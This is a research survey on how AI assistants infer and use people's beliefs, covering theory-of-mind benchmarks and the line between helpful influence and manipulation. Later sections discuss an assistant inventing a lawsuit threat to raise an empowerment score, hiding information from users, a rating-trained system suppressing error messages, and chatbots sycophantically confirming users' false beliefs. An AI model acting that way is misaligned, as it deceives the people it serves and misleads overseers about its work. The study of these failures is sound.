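Observing people in varied situations therefore helps most when a situation temporarily settles one of the unknowns. Once it is raining, Nadia and Ruth both know it. If both have left their umbrellas at home and a stall sells umbrellas at a price worth 6 units to them, Nadia will buy one and Ruth will get wet. The assistant learns that Nadia minds getting wet more, and it can then use what they do on ordinary mornings to work out what each believes about the weather.

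This still relies on Karni's convention, because it assumes that money is worth the same to the person in the rain as in the dry. That seems fine for umbrellas, but it would be a bad assumption for flood insurance, since money is worth much more to somebody whose house is under water. Observing more varied choices can't entirely replace such assumptions, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

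The assistant could also ask. An answer is still behaviour, and the person could be lying or not know her own mind. Few people lie about the weather, but someone who wants her umbrella packed may exaggerate the chance of rain. Answers about values are less reliable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change the answers. The assistant could ask Ruth whether she would still take the umbrella if the forecast gave a 20% chance of rain. This tests what the assistant needs to know without requiring her to put a number on how much she hates getting wet.

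When people can't ask, they rely on shared assumptions about what others are likely to want and believe. These assumptions are less uniform than they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions are also least reliable for someone with an unusual false belief, who may be the person most in need of help.

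### Does leaving out the goal avoid the problem?

Goal-agnostic assistance does not avoid the problem of interpreting behaviour, even if the assistant maximises ordinary empowerment, which ignores beliefs as well as goals. The assistant still has to know what a person is able to do, and abilities are as hard to separate from preferences as beliefs are.

Suppose a man always takes the lift to his office. He may be unable to climb stairs, he may dislike it, or he may think the stairwell is locked. An assistant that estimates abilities from the places people reach and the routes they take would conclude that he can't use the stairs. If he can, this mistake is safe when the assistant is deciding whether to switch off the lift, but when it is deciding whether to repair the stairwell lights, it would wrongly think the repair wouldn't help him.

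To estimate a person's effective power, the assistant must also estimate their beliefs, which requires estimating their preferences. For example, it can't infer what Ruth believes about the rain from her carrying an umbrella without also estimating how much she minds getting wet.

Caring about a wide range of goals does make it easier to choose help that works under every plausible explanation. Telling both women the forecast saves Ruth 0.2 units on an average morning, and Nadia loses only the time it takes to listen, whereas packing an umbrella for both, or for neither, is wrong for one of them. Similarly, the assistant can keep the lift running and put up a sign saying the stairs are open. If the lift has to close for repairs, no choice is safe under all three explanations, so the assistant should ask the man whether he can manage the stairs.

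## How well do current AI systems infer and use people's beliefs?

Asking a person what he believes helps only if the assistant can use the answer. If the man in the lift says he thought the stairwell was locked, the assistant has to work out that he will keep taking the lift until somebody tells him otherwise. Most assistants now run on large language models, whose training text includes many descriptions of people acting on false beliefs. These models may have learned a lot about beliefs without anyone giving them an explicit model of a mind.

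Language models now do very well at saying what people believe. They are less reliable at predicting what people will do because of those beliefs, and the few tests of actually choosing help that suits those beliefs have gone badly. For the adult who didn't see the toy being moved, the three tasks would be saying that he thinks the toy is in the first box, predicting that he will pull at its lid, and opening the other box.

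### Saying what somebody believes

The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an influential early test by Michal Kosinski. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks to rule out memorised answers. GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such tasks could make a model fail them. In one classic task, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. In many cases like this, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, passed the original task and failed the altered one. *ToMBench* (2024) compares this kind of success to that of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people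 around him.

Newer models do much better on questions like these. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories about everyday life that language models generated and people checked. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what she sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that nobody can see into the can. The three questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

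Guessing would score 50% on each question. The table gives the results for five of the 21 models.

| Model | Released | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
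| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-3.5 scored only 36.5% on awareness, so models have clearly improved. But the near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in all 1,147 stories, and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model from September 2024, scored 91.8% while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model understands people better.

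### Predicting what they will do

The low scores in the last two columns are more informative. GPT-4o did much worse than chance on the judgement question, so it wasn't guessing. It seems to have judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, because the model had that information. An assistant makes the same mistake if it has the information that café A is open and assumes that the woman walking past has it too.

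Some of the judgement errors may have a simpler explanation. The right answer is always that the person acted reasonably, and a model that is cautious about food safety may be less likely to give that answer about buying mouldy chips, regardless of what it understands about Mary. The behaviour question is a better test because it offers two specific actions.

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When asked to reason step by step, it wrote that the snake was hidden and that the neighbour would put safety first, then gave the same wrong answer.

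Putting the model's own answer about the person's awareness back into the prompt before asking what the person would do helped more than a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, which made little difference to either model. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement.

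In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) looked for other ways to close the gap in three small open models. Before each question, they took an answered question from a similar story and either put it in the prompt or trained the model on it for a few steps. The table shows the effect on the behaviour score of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from July 2024 that recognised mental states 99.4% of the time.

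| Help given | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief training on an answered question | 37.1% |
| Reminder | 63.2% |
| Answered question in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% |

So the model could do much better with help. As Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, that doesn't show that it had the knowledge all along. An answered question in the prompt might simply teach it that people in these stories never know what is going on. The improvement was also uneven, as the model's judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0% when the prompt included an answered question.

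Small differences on this test deserve little weight. Gu and colleagues scored a Llama model at 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement, but Saxena and colleagues scored the same model at 26.2% for judgement when it had no help. Differences in prompts or scoring can apparently change a result by more than a new generation of models does. Newer models aren't always better, since GPT-5 did worse on behaviour than o1-preview, which is almost a year older. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so we can't infer from these scores how the best models of late 2026 would do.

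The effect of the reminder suggests that assistants could predict what a person will do better simply by first asking themselves what she knows. But this is easy in the test, which states the fact that matters. In a real supermarket, there are thousands of things Mary doesn't know, and the assistant has to notice that the mould is the one that will affect what she does.

### When the mistaken person is the user

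Users often state false beliefs to assistants. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test that covers this case. In one of its 13 tasks, a user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even when X is false.

The published version of the study covers 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. The newer models had largely overcome this problem when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X". In those cases, falsehood reduced their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for the older models.

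This makes it likely that models can represent a false belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, argue that models mistakenly check whether a claim is true when the user has only asked what she believes. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. When the user said "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was higher for false claims.

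They then added instructions about fact-checking. Across four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I am certain", average accuracy on false claims was 48.3% with no instruction, 37.2% when the models had to check the facts, and 80.7% when they were forbidden to. Since the right answer is always yes, the ban might also have worked by making the models more agreeable. An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives some evidence against that. Reducing the model's attention to the claim raised its accuracy about false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. This brought little or no clear benefit in the other nine models.

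How much this failure matters is debatable. If a passenger says she believes the train on platform 1 goes to Leeds, and it goes to York, she needs a correction much more than confirmation that she believes it. But the assistant should also remember that she believed it. She may have told a friend to meet her in Leeds, and an assistant that keeps only the corrected fact wouldn't think to mention the friend. The Nature Asia summary gives a more serious case, in which a doctor has to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat him.

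### Acting on a prediction

A model can also predict somebody's behaviour correctly and then fail to use that prediction when it acts. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most tests miss this because they measure *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They think researchers should measure *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt to a particular partner. In people, we can usually assume that the first ability leads to the second, but in a language model it may not.

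Their example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move 100 times in a row. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure the model's *regret*, the number of points per round by which it falls short of the best possible play. Choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
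|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat (2023) | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 could predict the other player's moves but still played little better than at random. These models are now very old, and Riemer and colleagues report that Llama 3 did better, so the scores don't show how well current assistants perform. The argument for testing what a model does is less dated. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers it a deeper criticism than the worry that models have seen the test questions or rely on superficial heuristics.

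However, the game doesn't test whether a model can use somebody's beliefs, since an opponent who always plays rock doesn't need any. The counting program won easily without a theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by its results, without requiring an explicit model of another mind. For an assistant, that definition works as long as the person keeps doing what she has done before. It won't help much with the passenger who has only travelled to Hull, because her next journey depends on a timetable the assistant has never seen her use.

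Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested models on a task where beliefs do matter. The task resembles the experimenter's part in the box experiment. The model must give certain characters specified beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, it could let her see the clock there, send her out, and then move it.

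GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 online workers who had each passed two easy practice tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, scored in the middle, and two older Claude models did worst. For tasks involving false beliefs, Slater and colleagues also compared how well models acted with how well they answered questions about a matching story. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both.

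So the gap between knowing and doing is not a permanent feature of language models. But the tasks were simplified. The characters did nothing unless the model moved them, their beliefs followed fixed rules about what they had witnessed, and they had no goals that the model needed to discover. GPT-5's success also varied more than people's when the same task changed setting, for example from a hotel to a military base.

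*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Teams of AI agents carried out tasks in a simulated house, where each agent had private information and could send only a limited number of messages. For instance, one agent might know where a bowl had to go, while only another could enter that room. The researchers accepted a task only after checking that agents could complete it if everyone knew everything, so failures should mostly reflect poor handling of who knew what. After the tasks, the agents answered questions about one another's knowledge.

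| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions, standard | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 (2025) | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

The paper emphasises that all seven models scored 0% on the hard tasks while averaging 45.0% on the belief questions. A task counted as a success only if the team completed it in all three attempts, which is very unlikely for a team that succeeds about one time in twenty. The process that produced the hard tasks also used mostly examples that current models had failed, so low scores were almost guaranteed. On the standard tasks, both Gemini models showed the opposite gap, scoring higher on completing tasks than on answering belief questions.

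Juneja and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and attributed 93% to poor coordination over knowledge, such as not telling a partner something it needed or ignoring what the partner was unable to do. A household assistant could make both mistakes with a person. It might make the first by knowing that the boiler man has cancelled and never mentioning it because nobody asked.

### Knowing when to help

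The best test of an assistant is whether it gives the right help at the right time. Earlier tests with videos of people mostly have the model answer questions rather than help someone. In MMToM-QA (2024) and MuMA-ToM (2025), both by teams that include Tianmin Shu, a model receives video and text about what people do and must choose the right description of their beliefs or goals.

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) puts a robot in a simulated home with a person and lets it act. In one kind of task, the person has a false belief about the home, such as where an object is. In the other, she has an unstated goal that the robot has to infer from what she does, such as searching for something or repeatedly failing at an action. The robot should say and do nothing until the false belief or unstated goal stops her from continuing what she is doing. In one episode, David looks for an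 apple in the wrong place, and the robot gets it from the refrigerator and hands it to him.

The researchers connected existing models directly to the simulator and compared them with their own system, *MindClaw*.

| System | Helped in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 10.59% | 99.51% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 0.00% | 86.61% | 2.25% |
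| Qwen3-VL-30B (2025) | 12.05% | 94.27% | 0.00% |
| OneThinker (2025) | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| MindClaw (2026) | 35.71% | 99.90% | 14.36% |

OneThinker got a perfect score for staying silent because it never did anything. Most of the others almost never acted either, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they understood the person. Even MindClaw missed almost two-thirds of the occasions when somebody needed help, and it completed the task in only one episode in seven. Some of these failures are unrelated to understanding minds, because the robot also has to produce a correct sequence of commands.

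MindClaw keeps one table of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are, much like the two models in Chakraborti's work on robots that explain their plans. When the tables differ, it checks whether the difference is hindering the person. Without the table of beliefs, it completed no tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that an explicit record of beliefs can make an assistant more helpful, and it fits the finding that SimpleToM scores rise when a model is shown its own answer about what a person is aware of.

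The comparison with other systems is less convincing because MindClaw also uses rules that a language model drew from successful and failed practice episodes, and the other systems apparently had no such practice. Without these rules, MindClaw completed 3.06% of tasks, slightly fewer than GPT-5.4. It was still better at deciding when to step in, averaging 65.26% across the two measures of timing. GPT-5.4 averaged 55.05%, and a robot that never moved would have averaged 50%.

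MindHelper also relies on a debatable view of good help. If David thinks the apple is on the table, telling him that it is in the refrigerator immediately increases his effective power, because he could then get it whenever he wanted. MindHelper would treat this as an unnecessary interruption unless he was already looking for the apple. That rule is sensible in a kitchen, where people have many harmless false beliefs and constant corrections would be maddening, but it would be a bad one at the station, where a misprinted timetable doesn't affect the passenger until she is on the wrong train. To decide when to speak, an assistant has to weigh the disruption of interrupting against the harm of waiting, which depends on whether the person can still undo the mistake.

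The results for assistants that infer only goals, such as the one trained with MindZero, are somewhat better.

### How far can we trust the tests?

The usual objections are that models may have seen the test questions during training or may answer from shallow cues. Kosinski addressed the first by writing new tasks, but Ullman's transparent-bag version shows that those tasks don't rule out shallow cues. Gu and colleagues removed some obvious cues by avoiding words such as "sees" and "thinks", though their stories all have the same kind of answer. Their dataset, SimpleToM, has been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on it.

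Both problems tend to make models look better than they are, which is a reason to doubt high scores. They don't explain why GPT-5 recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, yet so often failed to predict what someone like her would do.

Low scores can mislead for other reasons. Telling models not to fact-check greatly improved their KaBLE results, and a reminder did the same for SimpleToM. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and other models trained to reason at length generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than similar models without that training. But on one test of nested beliefs, R1 did much better when the researchers removed the list of possible answers. A failure on such a test may therefore show only that a model handles one kind of question badly. This excuses an assistant only partly, at best, because users won't know which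 wording or reminder it needs.

Invented stories seem to me the most serious problem, because they affect high and low scores alike. An invented story has a right answer because its writer gave it one. Gu and colleagues generated 3,600 stories and kept only the 1,147 for which three annotators agreed on every point. This makes the scoring fair, but it removes ambiguous cases. Real behaviour is often ambiguous, like that of the woman who walks past café A, for which nobody could have written an answer key.

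*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) gives examples closer to what assistants face. A user who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, help with filling in the form, or an explanation of how taxes work. Someone who complains about his boss may want to ask for clarification about a project, but an assistant with access to his email could wrongly conclude that he wants to resign. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model can identify these possibilities, but not whether the assistant would check with him before sending a resignation letter.

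Accurate inferences about real users won't necessarily widen their options either. Street cites evidence that language models give less accurate answers to people who seem less knowledgeable. A model that does this has inferred something about what the user knows, but its response to that inference leaves her worse off.

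## When does changing someone's beliefs help them, and when does it manipulate them?

Knowing what someone believes makes it easier for an assistant to change that belief. It can tell a passenger with a misprinted timetable where the trains really go, or use her trust in the timetable to send her to the wrong city. Many cases are harder to judge than these two, partly because an assistant can give someone a true belief by showing her something false.

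### Correcting what people see

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) changed what users see to try to help people who systematically misjudge their surroundings. They had earlier changed a game's controls to fit the player's mistaken idea of its physics.

Suppose a woman is steering a robot by camera, and every distance looks to her one and a half times as long as it is. A wall 2 metres away looks 3 metres away, so she brakes too late. If the assistant redraws the wall as though it were 1.33 metres away, the inaccurate picture will lead her to believe, correctly, that the wall is 2 metres away.

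In general, the assistant chooses the altered observation $o'$ by

$$o' = \arg\min_{o} \; D\big(b_{\text{assistant}},\; b_{\text{person}}(\cdot \mid o)\big).$$

Here $b_{\text{assistant}}$ is the probability the assistant gives to each state of the world, $b_{\text{person}}(\cdot \mid o)$ is its prediction of what she would believe after seeing $o$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two are. To make that prediction, the assistant needs a model of how she turns what she sees into beliefs, so after each task it looks for one that would explain her actions. As before, this works only if the assistant already knows what she was trying to do. She might brake late because she doesn't mind scratching the robot, rather than because of what she believes.

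Twelve people tried the method on four tasks, and Reddy and colleagues report that performance improved substantially. The assistant helped differently in each task. In a driving game with a delayed picture, it showed a prediction of the current view. In *Lunar Lander*, it exaggerated the tilt shown on the craft's indicator.

The formula brings the person's beliefs closer to the assistant's beliefs, which may be wrong. If its sensors miss a glass door, the assistant may remove the reflection that would have warned her. The formula also works for any target belief, so somebody who replaced $b_{\text{assistant}}$ with a convenient falsehood could use it to mislead her.

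### Telling people they are mistaken

Telling people about a mistake is simpler. Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025), in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, tested this online with 110 participants and a simulated robot that tidied away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants saw where the toys were, then fog covered the room and the toys swapped places. The robot asked which side to start with and went there, except in one version, where it went to the other side.

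Each participant met one of four robots. The first announced the swap and asked which toy to fetch. The second announced the swap and carried on. The third picked up whatever it found in the chosen place and told the participant, "I am picking up the object that you suggested to pick up first". The fourth ignored the participant's choice and announced only that it was picking up the object.

Participants rated the first two robots as more transparent and as better at helping them understand the change. The second result is unsurprising because the other two robots never mentioned the swap. Asking which toy to fetch made no significant difference to either rating. The paper concludes that a robot which considers people's beliefs reduces misunderstandings, but the study did not record what participants believed about the toys. A robot that announced every moved object, without modelling anyone's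 beliefs, might have been rated just as highly.

The third robot shows how a defensible sentence can mislead. If a participant chose the left side because she wanted the teddy bear, the robot's sentence is defensible because it is holding the object from the left, but she will conclude that it is holding the teddy bear.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also ran their model on a case where someone hears about the swap and tells the robot to pick up the toy anyway. The model infers that she still has the false belief until she sees which toy the robot is carrying. That is a sensible precaution because people don't always believe what they hear, but she may have stopped caring which toy came first.

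In one study, people made sushi with a robot that pointed out the right ingredient when they were mistaken. They recovered from their mistakes much sooner than people who received no information. A hidden human controlled the robot, so the result is better evidence that timely correction helps than that a robot can provide it.

### Beliefs changed by accident

Assistants can also change beliefs without meaning to. For example, a robot tidies a woman's kitchen while she is at work. It moves the scissors from the left drawer to the right one, so she has a false belief about where they are. It also stacks her two identical frying pans, so she no longer knows which is for dairy. Nothing is broken, and she can still open both drawers, but she is worse off than she was that morning.

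Toryn Klassen, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and Sheila McIlraith called such changes *epistemic side effects*. An assistant causes one when something it does for another purpose leaves someone with a false belief or without knowledge she used to have.

Penalising the assistant for every belief it changes would also penalise it for correcting the timetable. It would be better to score it by how well she would do afterwards, acting on whatever she then believes, compared with how she would have done if it had left things alone. The robot would then have a reason to put the scissors back or leave a note, and to label the pans before stacking them. This works only if the robot knows what she believed and that the pans matter to her, so the word "(sometimes)" is apt in the title of the three researchers' 2022 paper on avoiding epistemic side effects.

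### When a false belief raises the score

An assistant scored by how well people do has no reason to avoid giving them false beliefs that help them. Heitzig and Potham score their agent by the goals people could attain, and they suspect it would sometimes create such beliefs.

Suppose two farmers share a pasture that recovers only if both graze it lightly. If both graze lightly, each can attain four goals, which is 2 bits of power. If both graze heavily, each can attain two goals, or 1 bit. Left alone, both graze heavily. The assistant tells each farmer that the other is counting animals and will go to court over any excess. Neither farmer would do this, but both believe the assistant and graze lightly, so each gains 1 bit of power. Because neither tests the threat, neither finds out that it is false.

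Heitzig and Potham expect this incentive to arise where people, left to themselves, tend to settle on an outcome that is bad for everyone, but they offer no formal analysis. They also question whether the behaviour is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased human power overall.

That defence leaves out the trust the assistant could lose by lying. Correcting the misprinted timetable was worth 1 bit to the passenger only because she would believe the correction. Farmers who catch the assistant lying about lawsuits have little reason to believe it on other subjects, such as train times. A long-term version of the metric could count this loss, but only to the extent that the assistant expected to be caught.

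Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for the difference between what people expect of one another and what the assistant predicts they will do. For one farmer, the score might be

$$W - \lambda\, D(\mu, \pi),$$

where $W$ is her power, μ is what she expects of her neighbour, π is the assistant's prediction and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that he will sue if she grazes heavily, and the assistant puts the chance at 10%. By a standard measure of divergence, relative entropy, the two differ by 2.54 bits. The lie increases her power by 1 bit, so it still pays whenever λ is below 0.39. The penalty sets a price on lying and doesn't forbid it.

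Some lies would incur no penalty. Suppose each farmer is willing to hold back if the other does, and the assistant tells each that the other has promised to. Neither has promised, but both now hold back, so their expectations are correct and the divergence is zero. The penalty also covers only beliefs about people. If the assistant tells both farmers that short grass is poisonous, their beliefs about each other may still be accurate.

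### Withholding things for someone's own good

The same agent might keep dangerous things from people, which would sometimes be *paternalism*: restricting someone's choices for her own benefit without her agreement. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham predicted that it would provide the means of self-harm only if it believed that the person was "sufficiently rational" and would most probably not harm herself. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* drops the rationality condition and adds that the agent would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others. That restriction is easier to defend because the people at risk haven't chosen the risk.

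A woman wants a climbing rope. She can attain eight goals in any month without it and twelve with it, so the rope increases her power from 3 bits to 3.58. But using it carries a small chance each month of an accident that would leave her with 0 bits for good. If the assistant adds up her bits over time with a monthly discount factor of 0.99, it gives her the rope only if that chance is below about 1 in 500. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is about 1 in 5,000. Heitzig and Potham's formula would be stricter because it gives more weight to very low power.

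As with the pill that causes a coma, the calculation doesn't depend on whether she understands the risk. John Stuart Mill thought such understanding was crucial. In *On Liberty* (1859), he considered a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may hold him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. By this reasoning, the climber should get both the accident figures and the rope. For an assistant that maximises effective power, the figures matter only if they change what she does. If she reads them and still wants to climb, the risk is unchanged, so the assistant has the same reason to withhold the rope.

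An assistant has to judge a person's rationality from her behaviour, which requires assuming something about what she wants. If it assumes that climbers want to avoid falling, a woman who keeps choosing hard routes will seem to be choosing badly. A condition about rationality would therefore make people with unusual goals the first to lose options.

It also matters how the assistant withholds something. If it refuses to buy the rope, she can go to a shop, but if it never mentions the town's climbing club, she may not realise that she has anything to object to.

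### Hiding things from someone whose goals you share

Even an assistant rewarded only when the person gets what she wants sometimes does best by interfering with what she observes. Scott Emmons and colleagues showed this in 2024 for assistance games where neither side sees everything.

An assistant may hide information from a person to learn her preferences. Suppose it has to order a woman's next 200 lunches, all curry or all pasta, and plans to copy what she chooses today. Her favourite is worth 1 unit more to her than the other. Today the canteen has a notice offering a free dessert with curry, worth 3 units. If she sees it, she will take the curry whichever she prefers, and the assistant will learn nothing. It will then have an even chance of ordering the wrong dish for all 200 lunches, so she will lose 100 units on average. If the assistant hides the notice, she will pick her favourite.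 She then loses 2 units if she prefers pasta and nothing if she prefers curry, since she gets the dessert anyway.

This reason no longer applies if she can tell the assistant which she prefers, or if she considers what the assistant will learn from her choice. For example, someone who preferred pasta might turn down the dessert to show the assistant that.

Another reason is that people make mistakes. Hiding bad flights can make a traveller more likely to pick a good one, just as a shorter menu can help someone who chooses unreliably.

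Hiding information can even be a way to communicate. An assistant that can't speak might switch off one of an operator's gauges as an agreed signal to leave the building. She loses the reading but learns that she should leave, which is more important.

These cases are benign because the assistant shares the person's reward. A system trained on people's ratings may hide things to get better ratings, like the one that suppressed error messages because its evaluator preferred a clean log. The person sees a clean log or a short list of flights either way, so she can't tell from the output which kind of assistant she has.

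### What happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

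Unlike the measures in earlier sections, this one concerns what happens rather than what a person is able to do. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If she asks an AI to draft her public comment and it misstates her position, she has been disempowered, even though she could have written the comment herself. By contrast, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill but not, in this sense, any power.

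A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, or whether a conversation could lead to it. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Kind of disempowerment | In the forest example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate beliefs | She comes to think the forest is scrubland | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
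| Inauthentic value judgements | She is pressed into putting economic needs first | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions that don't fit her values | She submits a comment that misstates her view | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first figure would mean about 76,000 severe cases. Risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

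Chatbots risked giving users false beliefs mostly by agreeing with them, and rarely by making things up. Users brought suspicions or grand ideas about themselves, the chatbot emphatically confirmed them, and the users built on its answer. The beliefs at risk were most often about what other people were thinking. A chatbot that is given one side of a couple's quarrel has little evidence of what the absent partner thinks. If it confidently diagnoses him anyway, the user can come away with a false belief about him when she could have asked him directly.

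Users also seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues then tested a model that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring answers did little to increase or reduce disempowerment.

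The percentages are rough. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the main check was that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. A classifier could rate every severe case as moderate and still pass that check. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss anyone who regretted a decision a week later. The data cover one company's product, and two of the four authors work there. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether the models or the users changed.

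Sharma and colleagues make one exception that bears on paternalism. They think immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis.

### Truth, openness and endorsement

One test of legitimate influence is whether it leaves people with true beliefs. We have to apply it to the beliefs, not the words or pictures that produced them. Otherwise we would mistakenly reject the exaggerated tilt indicator and accept the robot holding the wrong toy.

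Even then, accuracy is not enough to rule out manipulation. An assistant could tell the woman deciding about the forest only the accurate facts that favour the development. It could also make its own claims come true. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that makes trades to validate a false market prediction. Value judgements are harder still, because there may be no fact to check them against.

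Another test is openness, or whether the influence would still work if the person knew how and why the assistant was using it. A pilot can know that her display exaggerates the tilt and still fly better with it. The farmers would ignore the threat of a lawsuit if they knew the assistant had made it up. A user who knew her chatbot tended to agree with everyone would give its agreement less weight. The test is imperfect, because some influence, such as an advertisement that makes people hungry, works even when they know its purpose. The hidden canteen notice also seems to fail the test, since it works only while the woman doesn't know about it, but she could agree in advance to be checked this way occasionally.

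A third possible test is whether the person endorses the influence afterwards. This can fail, as the Claude conversations show. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs, but most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still believed them, so they had no reason for regret. The test can also fail in the other direction, since someone told that her business plan won't work may resent the person who told her, even if the warning was accurate.

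| Influence | Are the resulting beliefs true? | Would it work if she knew? | Would she endorse it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating the tilt indicator | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Inventing the threat of a lawsuit | No | No | Perhaps, since she gains from it |
| Inventing the neighbour's promise | Yes, once both hold back | Probably not | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Giving only the facts that favour the development | Yes, as far as they go | Less well | Perhaps, if she never hears the rest |
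| Confirming a user's suspicions | Often not | Less well | Usually, while she still believes them |

Openness is the best way to distinguish help from manipulation, but an assistant that only imagines telling the person what it is doing has to predict how they would react, and it may predict the reaction that suits it. Actually telling them is safer. A pilot who knows about the exaggerated display can switch it off and see whether she flies better without it.
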